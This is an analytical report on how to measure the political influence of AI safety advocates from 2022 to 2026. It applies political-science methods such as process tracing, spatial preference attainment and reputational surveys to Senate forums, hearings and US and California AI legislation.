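# Measuring the political influence of AI safety advocacy

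## What political influence means and whose influence is being measured

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main policy aim is to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, for example if people lose control of it or use it to build a biological weapon. They were trying to shape government policy well before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Observers disagree about how much they have succeeded, and the events of the past four years can support very different answers.

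In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two well-known scientists who share the advocates' worries, and from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. That October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later Roll Call published *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and by the end of the month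 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

These events differ in kind, though in sequence they look like a rise, a fall and perhaps the start of a recovery. Testimony is contact with lawmakers, an executive order is a policy, and a negotiation may produce nothing. People who disagree about whether the advocates gained or lost influence may have different events in mind.

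### Influence, access and preference attainment

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with their preferences. Shaping a decision means causing it to differ from what decision-makers would have done without that actor, an unobserved alternative called the counterfactual. Access is direct contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting, a briefing or testimony. Preference attainment is how close a policy outcome comes to what a group wanted, whatever the cause.

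Suppose the residents of a street want the council to cut the speed limit from 30 miles an hour to 20. If they get an hour with the mayor and the council leaves the limit at 30, as it always meant to, they had access but no influence. If they never contact anyone and a national rule sets the limit at 20 on every residential street, they get what they wanted but did nothing to bring it about. If the council plans to raise the limit to 40 and drops the plan because of the meeting, the residents have lowered the limit by 10 miles an hour from what it would have been, even though it is still 10 above what they wanted.

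The public record is the same for the residents whom the mayor ignored and the residents who stopped the increase. In both cases it shows a meeting followed by a limit of 30, and the only difference is what the council privately planned. Let P be the limit the residents prefer, O the actual limit, and C the limit there would have been without their campaign. Then |O − P| is the distance between the outcome and what they wanted, and |C − P| − |O − P| is how much closer their campaign brought the outcome to what they wanted. For the residents who stopped the increase, this second quantity is |40 − 20| − |30 − 20| = 10. For the ignored residents and those helped by the national rule, it is 0. It is negative when a campaign provokes a backlash that leaves its supporters worse off than if they had done nothing.

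O is usually on the public record, P takes some research to find, and C is often disputed. Dür points out that a group that fails to get its way may still have prevented something worse, because rivals were pushing in the other direction. This matters when judging 2025, a bad year for the advocates in Washington. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. The advocates had opposed the moratorium, so the vote may reflect their influence, but state governors, child-safety groups and many others had opposed it too.

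Public opinion also complicates the counterfactual. Dür warns that a researcher may overestimate a group's influence if voters already back its position. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Senators who take up AI safety might be following those voters. It is harder to determine whether the advocates frightened the voters in the first place.

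*Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are their own perceptions, and the success they describe need not be luck. Officials may look after economically important interests before anyone asks, which the study treats as a form of power. A large AI company could plausibly have this kind of power, but a campaign group with twenty staff hardly could.

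*Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) distinguishes access, which a policymaker must grant, from involvement, which a group can have whenever it likes. When the White House asked the public in 2025 what its AI action plan should contain, it received more than 10,000 comments, but these show only involvement because anyone could send one. Senator Bernie Sanders granted access in September 2026 by arranging a closed-door briefing for his colleagues. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) lists the expected speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra.

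Halpin and Fraussen add a third concept, prominence, which describes a group that officials treat as representing a whole viewpoint. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, came close to that position in September 2026, though the attention was unwelcome. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X after several AI leaders had called for slower development. A movement can be prominent in this sense without having any access to the officials who name it.

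### The chain from resources to survival

Andrews and Edwards (2004), in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, look for advocates' influence in five places: setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, winning favourable policies, shaping how agencies carry those policies out, and changing the lasting priorities and resources of political institutions. For AI policy, it helps to expand these into seven stages by adding money and staff at the start, separating a policy's wording from its passage, and focusing the last stage on whether the policy lasts.

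| Link | What happens | Where it leaves traces |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Donors give money and groups hire staff | Grants, lobbying reports, election spending |
| Access | Officials agree to meet or hear advocates | Witness lists, meeting records |
| Agenda | Officials seriously consider an issue or option | Bills under discussion, officials' speeches |
| Text | Drafters put advocates' ideas into a bill or order | Successive drafts, shared wording |
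| Adoption | A legislature or executive makes the text binding | Votes, signatures, vetoes |
| Implementation | Agencies carry the policy out | Appointments, budgets, mandates |
| Survival | The policy stays in force with its substance intact | Repeals, amendments, federal rules that override state law |

Influence need not develop in this order. A shock can put an issue on the agenda first, and advocates then gain access because officials suddenly want to hear from someone. The Senate talks of September 2026 may be an example. LaCasse relays a report that the main reason for them was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction.

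Advocacy can also succeed at one stage and fail at the next. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), had the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so it got as far as text and failed at adoption. Biden's order was adopted and began to be implemented, but it did not survive. If we count only the laws now in force, both score zero, the same as a bill that never had a hearing. Dür describes the opposite mistake, in which a researcher sees a proposal pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when in fact they had shaped its contents before it became public.

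### Who the advocates are

Some advocates work at research institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, which publish studies and advise officials. Others run campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. A few funders support many of these organisations, and the best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Other advocates are individual scientists, above all Hinton and Bengio, who get a hearing because of their research.

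Many of these people came to the subject through effective altruism or are funded by it. Nobody seems to have published a count, and the number would depend heavily on who counts as connected to the movement. Scribner writes that effective altruism has helped to shape and fund parts of AI safety, so a count based on grants would probably include a good share of the institutes and campaign groups, and more than a count based on what people call themselves. For example, Scribner recounts that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

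The overlap matters because effective altruism went through two public crises in little more than a year. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars in customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and his foundation, which had funded AI safety work, collapsed with the exchange. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

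On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Both had ties to effective altruism, so many commentators saw the episode as a defeat for that movement, although the board's statement did not mention AI safety.

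The effective altruism movement lost money and reputation when FTX collapsed, and it lost two seats on the board of the leading AI company in the OpenAI crisis, so people understandably expected its influence to decline. These were losses of resources, and their effects further along the chain are a separate question. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, writes that the movement faded briefly into the background after FTX and returned to the news in 2026 through its feud with the White House, but this account describes publicity rather than influence. Within twelve months of FTX's bankruptcy, Bengio and Russell appeared at a Senate hearing, Biden issued his order, and the first international AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. In October 2023, Politico ran the headline "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington".

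The timing of events makes the comparison even less reliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so a change in the advocates' standing after the bankruptcy could also be due to ChatGPT. The change of president is a more immediate explanation for the federal turn of 2025 than the events involving OpenAI's board.

### Where the movement ends

Anyone measuring influence also has to decide how to classify AI companies that ask for regulation. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) lists Anthropic among the major donors to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation. OpenAI is harder to classify. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a donor to Leading the Future, an anti-regulation political fund, but LaCasse reports that in September 2026 the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Whether OpenAI counts as an advocate depends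 on the period being measured and on whether Brockman's donations are attributed to the company.

There are arguments both for and against including AI companies when measuring the influence of AI safety advocacy. Forlini notes that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they wanted to make AI safe, and excluding the companies leaves all of them out. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If so, including the companies means partly measuring the influence of the industry.

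Andrews and Edwards offer a strict rule. They study organisations whose primary focus is making public-interest claims and pursuing social change, and they leave out those that supply resources or join political debates only now and then. Their rule would exclude Anthropic, which sells AI, and Coefficient Giving, which gives grants. That is too strict for some purposes, since funders and scientists do much of the work. Three definitions cover the range:

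- Narrow: research institutes and campaign groups, independent of AI companies, whose main policy aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, together with the people who speak for them.
- Middle: the narrow group, plus its funders and the university or independent scientists who publicly press for the same aim.
- Broad: the middle group, plus AI companies and their staff whenever they ask for binding rules against catastrophic risk.

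A person with two positions counts under the organisation they are speaking for. Tegmark is a professor at MIT, but when he speaks for the Future of Life Institute he falls under the narrow definition. All three definitions exclude organisations that sign one letter and do nothing further. They also exclude legislators, since those are the people the advocates are trying to influence.

The number of AI safety advocates at the July 2023 hearing depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition, none of the three witnesses was an advocate. Under the middle one, Bengio and Russell were, and under the broad one so was Amodei. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines that hearing and five others in the same series, with 21 witnesses in all, and describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry. An executive like Amodei can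 therefore be counted as evidence of either the movement's access or industry dominance.

Bill text raises the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened SB 1047, and the bill's author accepted several of them. Under the broad definition, part of the movement won changes it wanted, but under the narrow and middle definitions, the movement lost ground to a company outside it.

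### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy.
- 16 May 2023: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee opens its "Oversight of AI" hearings.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within five days.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
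- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 29 September 2026: Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar confirm that the Senate will take no committee action on an AI safety bill before the election.
- 3 November 2026: US voters elect a new Congress.

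## How political scientists try to isolate influence

Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a group's involvement, because nobody can rerun the decision. Dür sorts their methods into three approaches. Process tracing follows a decision step by step to see whether a group's efforts led to it. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Attributed influence relies on the judgment of participants or close observers. Dür expects process tracing to make groups look weaker than they are and preference attainment to make them look stronger. Two careful people could therefore disagree about the influence of AI safety advocates simply because they used different methods.

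### Process tracing

Researchers who use process tracing draw on documents, press reports and interviews for evidence of what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, which officials it reached, how they responded, how closely the decision matched its wishes and whether the group was satisfied afterwards. Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company heads, and its role in the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles pointed out that the Round Table had access to the key decision-makers, that its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and that its activity coincided with the relaunch.

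We would expect these facts if the Round Table was influential, but how much they prove depends on how likely they would be if it had made no difference. To survive, a claim must pass what methodologists call a "hoop test". For instance, if a group caused a clause to appear in a bill, it must have asked for that clause, or something like it, beforehand. Passing this test proves little, because others may have asked for the same thing. In a "smoking-gun test", researchers look for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as an email in which the drafter thanks the group for its wording. Most such emails never become public, so not finding one does little to disprove the claim.

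Bayes' theorem puts numbers on this. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose an analyst starts out 40% confident (an invented figure) that an advocacy group caused an AI bill to include a clause on incident reporting.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group caused the clause | Chance of finding it if the group did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
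|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group asked for the clause before it appeared | 95% | 50% | 56% | 6% |
| The drafter's email thanks the group for the wording | 20% | 1% | 93% | 35% |

For the email, the calculation is (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60), which is about 0.93. If the analyst searches for the email and doesn't find it, confidence should fall only from 40% to 35%. Dür warns that researchers often go much further and treat a lack of evidence as proof that there was no influence. Much lobbying happens in private, so anyone who insists on evidence for every step will miss some real influence.

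Interviews can fill the gaps, but lobbyists like to claim influence and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. People also misremember and turn unconnected events into a story. Researchers tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach, which in EU studies usually means Commission officials in Brussels, who may prefer one version of events.

Researchers who agree on the facts can still disagree about what counts as influential. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for pollution damage. The fund was never created, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

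The amount of lobbying is also a poor guide to influence. The European Commission probably anticipates how farmers will react before it proposes any agricultural reform, so farmers may not need to lobby much. Other groups lobby hard on lost causes to attract members or keep the ones they have.

Process tracing takes so much work that researchers can apply it to only a few decisions, and they tend to pick the most contentious ones. SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, is an obvious candidate in AI policy. It drew far more attention than most state AI bills, so findings about it may not apply to the others.

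### Preference attainment and the spatial formula

To measure preference attainment, researchers place policies and groups on a scale. They take the groups' positions from interviews, experts or documents, which they read by hand or with text-scaling software. Let q be the status quo, x the group's ideal point and o the outcome. The group's success is

|q − x| − |o − x|

which is how much closer policy moved to what the group wanted. To get influence, we replace q with o′, the outcome we would expect without the group:

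|o′ − x| − |o − x|

The calculation from the speed limit example also applies to AI policy. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for no rules on frontier models, to 100, for the strictest rules anyone proposes. The status quo is 0, an advocacy group wants 90, and the legislature passes a law at 30. Policy was 90 points from the group's position and is now 60 points away, so the group's success is 90 − 60 = 30. If the legislature would have passed a law at 25 anyway, which is 65 points away, the group's influence is only 65 − 60 = 5.

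Small errors in o′ can greatly change the estimate of influence. If the analyst can only narrow o′ to between 15 and 35, the group's influence could be anywhere from 15 to −5, where a negative value would mean a backlash. The success score would still be exactly 30, which may be part of why people prefer to report it.

Some studies use an early official position in place of o′. Dür describes how Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz examined 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. They took each group's distance from the lead ministry's initial position and subtracted its distance from the country's final position. This works if the initial position shows what the ministry would have done without lobbying. But a ministry may have allowed for a powerful group's objections before it took any position, in which case the group gets no credit. Voters may also have chosen politicians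 who already agreed with the group, perhaps after it helped in the election campaign. Another way to estimate o′ is to look at similar places or periods where nobody campaigned.

Even for measuring success, the status quo is sometimes the wrong starting point. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall 2014) shows that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, which is the policy that applies if negotiators fail to agree. In the United States, if Congress passes no federal AI law, state laws such as California's SB 53 remain. Suppose those state laws amount to 40 on the invented scale, and Congress replaces them with a federal law at 30. The advocates gained 30 relative to a federal status quo of 0, but lost 10 relative to the state laws that would have remained if the bill had failed.

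Groups can also misstate what they want. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of how Italy's professional orders responded to a liberalisation programme in 2006, points out that a group seeking change has a reason to exaggerate its demands, because it expects to bargain. How much this distorts the result depends on the formula. Suppose the group in the invented example said 90 but really wanted 50. Its success is still 30, because x cancels out whenever both the status quo and the outcome fall short of it:

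(x − q) − (x − o) = o − q

A researcher who instead reports the share of demands the group won will get 33% using its stated position and 60% using its real one. Such choices also matter in real data. Bernhagen and his co-authors calculated a measure of relative improvement both as a difference and as a fraction, and the two versions correlated at only 0.54.

The Italian study concludes that researchers can quantify influence only for groups that defend the status quo while a legislature is deciding, because such a group's ideal point is the existing policy. That seems too strict, since the difference formula often still works when groups exaggerate their positions. But the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws does have an advantage as a case to study, because the advocates were defending the status quo and had less reason to disguise what they wanted.

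Another variant, which Dür calls paired comparisons, takes two groups at a time and compares how close their positions were to the outcome. It penalises groups with extreme positions. When researchers applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the European Community and Japan and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries, perhaps because the method ignored how far the United States had pulled the text from where it would otherwise have been. Similarly, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development could move a legislature a long way and still be further from the final law than a trade association that did no lobbying.

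Researchers also have to decide which issues count. A group that wins on 20% of the issues in a bill may have won on every issue it cares about, so counting all the issues could understate its influence.

### Luck

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. A lucky group gets what it wants because others would have delivered it anyway. In the invented example, 25 of the advocates' 30 points came from luck.

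Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, recorded the positions of 1,043 non-state actors, mostly businesses and citizen groups, on 112 controversial issues in 70 proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what businesses wanted. Their explanation is that the Commission gains powers and resources by passing new regulation, and citizen groups often want the same regulation.

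They acknowledge that their data show success and cannot rule out luck. They add that if only luck mattered, success should not depend on an organisation's type. But by their own account, the Commission had its own reasons to do what citizen groups wanted, so those groups could have been lucky on one issue after another. Their data also begin with the Commission's proposals, so they exclude anything that businesses had kept off the agenda.

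One way to check for luck is to predict outcomes without information about who lobbied. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for AI systems that simulate policy-making, includes a small backtest of this kind in an appendix. It rates eleven real AI measures on public salience, meaning how much people worry about the problem, and on cost to industry. The three measures with high salience and low cost, which restricted election deepfakes, robocalls with AI voices and non-consensual AI imagery, all became law. Of the five high-cost measures, four failed, including a licensing and liability scheme for frontier models. The exception was a set of transparency duties for general-purpose AI, which passed in a place with a strong culture of regulation. Of the other three measures, an anti-discrimination law and an executive directive on AI safety went through at medium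 cost, and a plan to make companies' voluntary commitments binding failed despite its low cost.

If we predict that high-cost measures fail and all others pass, we get nine of the eleven right, compared with six if we predict that everything passes. So a crude rule that ignores advocacy does fairly well, and anyone who credits a group with one of these outcomes should explain why it would not have happened without the group.

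The backtest can't support much more than that. It covers only eleven cases, and the researchers rated the costs by hand when each measure's fate was already known. It also comes from an earlier version of their system, and Le and colleagues do not claim it as a result of the paper. Advocates may also have affected the ratings. A campaign that frightens voters raises salience, and a sponsor who drops the most expensive provisions lowers the cost. California rejected SB 1047 and a year later adopted SB 53, which required less of developers. That fits the pattern, but it doesn't show that advocates had no part in getting SB 53 passed.

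As a more useful baseline, the same paper reports that 14 of the 558 AI-related bills introduced in Congress since 2015 became law, or about 2.5%. Because most of these bills fail, the failure of any one of them is very little evidence about its supporters' influence. Le and colleagues also tried to predict which measures would pass in a set drawn from many jurisdictions. They scored each method by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it predicts correctly. A language model given a description of the measure scored 0.80, while a prediction based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86. The language model did better than that, at 0.89, only when it was also given the events that had led up to the measure. If advocates passed more laws in one year than in another, they may therefore just have moved their efforts to places where laws pass more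 easily.

### Acceptance and new advantages

A single scale is better suited to measuring influence on a bill than the success of a movement. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945 and recorded two outcomes for each. The first, acceptance, meant that the group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, such as by consulting or negotiating with it. The second, new advantages, meant that those people got what the group asked for.

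Officials may accept a group's leaders without giving the group any new advantages, or grant its demands while still ignoring its leaders. This helps explain why people talk past each other about the influence of AI safety advocates. In 2023 the advocates had a good deal of acceptance, including Senate testimony and a summit at Bletchley Park, and some new advantages from Biden's executive order. In 2025 they lost both in Washington but gained SB 53 in California. The closed-door Senate briefing planned for September 2026 would count as acceptance, while the talks that stalled that month produced no new advantages.

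Gamson's scheme needs some adjusting to fit AI safety advocacy. The advocates hope to protect nearly everyone, and the main benefit would be that a catastrophe does not happen, so in practice a researcher would have to count policies. Gamson also asked only whether the advantages arrived during a group's campaign or soon after it, without assuming that the group had caused them, so luck is as much of a problem as it is for preference attainment.

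### Attributed influence

A much simpler method is to ask people who was influential, usually through surveys in which groups rate themselves or each other, or outside experts rate them all. Another advantage, according to Dür, is that respondents can consider every channel of influence at once, from private meetings to election campaigns, whereas a researcher working from documents may see only one.

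Survey answers measure perceptions of influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has all the influence. Experts may be thinking of one famous case, or repeating the common belief that big companies are powerful. Surveys also rarely establish what a group changed.

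Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, tested how well perceptions of influence match preference attainment. They invited 680 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy to take a survey and got 312 usable responses. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed the organisations it considered influential. They measured reputational influence by counting how often others named each organisation. To measure preference attainment, they took 44 multiple-choice items from official consultations on two energy and climate bills and checked whether parliament's final version matched each organisation's answers.

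Self-perceived and reputational influence agreed modestly. Neither was closely related to preference attainment, and reputation and attainment showed no common trend. Organisations got the outcome they preferred in 61% of 4,957 cases, yet nobody named more than half of them as influential.

The measures differed more starkly when organisations were compared by political budget. Those with larger budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often, but they were slightly less likely to get what they wanted. Each step up a seven-step budget scale was associated with about 5% lower odds of success on each item. Perhaps wealthier organisations take on harder fights, so they could have had a lot of influence and still lost more often. The study cannot settle this, because its attainment measure does not estimate what parliament would have done without them.

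Oeri and colleagues also looked at how organisations spent their money. Taking part in parliamentary hearings accounted for about a quarter of the link between budget and self-perceived influence, but no single activity accounted for a statistically significant part of the link between budget and preference attainment. These estimates rest on strong causal assumptions that nobody can fully test. Still, they suggest that an AI safety group that hires more staff and testifies more often will feel and look more influential, whether or not it gets more of what it wants.

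An organisation could score well on the attainment measure for getting its way on a law that never took effect, because Swiss voters rejected one of the two bills in a 2021 referendum.

Dür recommends combining methods to offset their biases, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. One existing procedure compares a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and the researcher's process tracing. Dür admits that combining methods doesn't settle what to do when they disagree, and the Swiss results suggest that they often will.

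### Press verdicts on AI lobbying

Most claims about who is winning in AI policy rely on attributed influence, but without a survey to measure it. For example, Politico ran a headline in October 2023 about a network of AI advisers taking over Washington. In May 2024, the same reporter wrote that a new wave of industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand. According to the second story, IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign that also involved the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaigners presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

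The 2024 story included some evidence that lawmakers had changed their minds. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before, now said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had spoken with IBM and its allies for months. He said more of his colleagues were questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous.

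The lobbying explanation passes a hoop test, since the lobbying came before the reported change of mood, but the evidence is far from a smoking gun. Senator Todd Young gave Politico a different explanation: people became more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models. He may have been right, or much of what they learned may have come from lobbyists. The story was also mostly about what lawmakers said. Congress had not passed a frontier-model law, but given how few AI bills it passes, it probably would not have done so even without IBM's lobbying.

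The people who make such judgments often have something to gain from them. Dür notes that a group may exaggerate a rival's influence to create a public backlash. Critics of the AI safety movement had a reason to describe it as a secretive network in 2023, and its supporters had a reason to describe corporate spending as massive in 2024. Industry lobbyists want clients to believe that they are winning. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 have the same weakness as evidence, because politicians benefit more from attacking an enemy that seems powerful and hidden than one that seems weak.

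We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to discount these claims. Suppose again that we are 40% confident that a group has real influence, and its opponent says it does. If the opponent would say so 90% of the time when the group has influence and 80% of the time when it doesn't, our confidence should rise only to 43%. Now suppose the opponent normally dismisses the group as irrelevant, and would concede its influence 30% of the time when it is real and 5% when it is not. The same claim should then raise our confidence to 80%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why it matters so much who is speaking and what they usually say.

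By this standard, the two Politico headlines are weak evidence that power changed hands between October 2023 and May 2024. The details in the articles are better evidence because other people can check them. Lieu's change of tone is on the record, and a researcher could find out whom he met in between, whether he had planned a bill and dropped it, and whether colleagues who never met the lobbyists also changed their minds.

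## Meetings, hearings and testimony as evidence of access

It would be hard to find out whom Lieu met, because members of Congress don't have to publish their diaries. Hearings and official forums are better documented because their guest lists are usually published. To measure access from these lists, a researcher has to decide which events to include, how to categorize the participants, and what total to compare the advocates against. These choices can change the result more than any real change in access would. It also helps to record who sent the invitations and what each event was about.

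### The eighth Insight Forum

In autumn 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", so we would expect more AI safety advocates there than at the others. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 participants. The appendix to the policy roadmap that the hosts published in May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gives the same number.

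Under the narrow definition, only one of the 17 was an advocate, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The middle definition adds Bengio and Russell. The broad one also adds Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, because both companies' chief executives had asked the Senate for binding rules earlier that year. The advocates' share is therefore 6%, 18% or 29%, depending on the definition. If one analyst used the narrow definition for 2023 and another used the broad one for an identical forum in 2026, access would appear to have grown fivefold.

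Some of the other guests are hard to classify. Huey-Meei Chang worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped to found, but she specialised in Chinese science and technology. She would count as an advocate under a rule based on funding but not under one based on policy aims. Rocco Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that studied biological threats, including those from AI. As a safeguard, two people could classify the list separately, using written rules, and publish the cases on which they disagreed.

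The denominator can also be wrong if the guest list is incomplete. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, names only 15 guests, omitting Chang and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Anyone who treated it as the full list would get shares of 7%, 20% and 33%.

Being on the list did not guarantee much speaking time. The forum lasted two hours, so the 17 guests had about seven minutes each if they all spoke equally, and they may not have. Several people told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of airtime at the fourth forum. The advocates also shared the eighth forum with sceptics, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Russell told Miller he was a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a financial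 interest in denying extreme risk.

By Miller's count, only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth forum. More than 65 senators attended the first, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, but they could not ask questions. Staff may matter more than senators, however. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) predicted that any substantive work would happen in committees, among key lawmakers' staff. Miller describes the room at the eighth forum as more crowded than usual with guests and staffers. A guest at the seventh told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that about 80 staffers were taking notes.

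The senators chose the guests and the topic. Schumer included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in his plans when he announced the series in June 2023, so the topic was already on the Senate's agenda when the advocates spoke in December. They may have helped to put it there, for example through the earlier open letter calling for a pause, but a guest list can't show that.

### All nine forums

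Lazzaro reports 165 guests at the nine forums, and Miller's figures add up to the same total. The working group's appendix has 174 entries, but five people appear twice, so it names 169 people. The whole difference between 165 and 174 comes from the first forum, for which Miller counts 22 guests and the appendix lists 31. Some of the extra names probably belong to colleagues who accompanied a chief executive. For instance, the appendix lists Nick Clegg as well as Zuckerberg, both from Meta. Miller and the appendix also sometimes give different names. For the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum, Miller lists Janelle Jones and the appendix lists Alvin Velazquez.

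These discrepancies hardly affect the advocates' share, because so few advocates attended. Only two people at the nine forums clearly meet the narrow definition: Bourgon and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who attended the second forum, on innovation. The middle definition gives four and the broad one eight, if we count everyone from Anthropic and OpenAI. That makes 1%, 2% or 5% of the 174 places. Three more guests could arguably be counted: Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, and the two leaders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on social media as well as AI. Including all three would raise the narrow share to 3%.

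So the advocates' share ranged from 1% to 29%, depending on the definition and on whether the total is all nine forums or only the eighth. The higher figure describes access to a discussion of catastrophic risk, and the lower one to the Senate's discussion of AI as a whole. The choice of figure can therefore support either critics' claims that alarmists captured the Senate or advocates' complaints that they were ignored.

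It is more useful to compare advocates' attendance with that of other groups. Miller counts 13 trade unionists among the 127 guests at the first seven forums, or about 10%. Tegmark was the only clear advocate at those seven forums under the narrow definition. At the first six, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 to see whose assumptions the senators came to share. She categorized the 21 witnesses by background, such as technology industry, academia, media or government, and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. She identifies three assumptions common across the hearings: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies need to lead it to protect American values. She concludes that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted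 them, which made stricter regulation seem infeasible or even un-American.

The industry's share of the witnesses is less clear than Leach suggests. She writes that its representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them (38%) simply as tech industry. Another three have mixed labels, among them Bengio, whom she classifies under both academia and the tech industry. Including these three brings the share to 52%. Adding two former insiders, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and William Saunders, who had left the company's technical staff, brings it to 62%. Both had become critics of OpenAI, so it would be odd to treat their testimony as industry influence.

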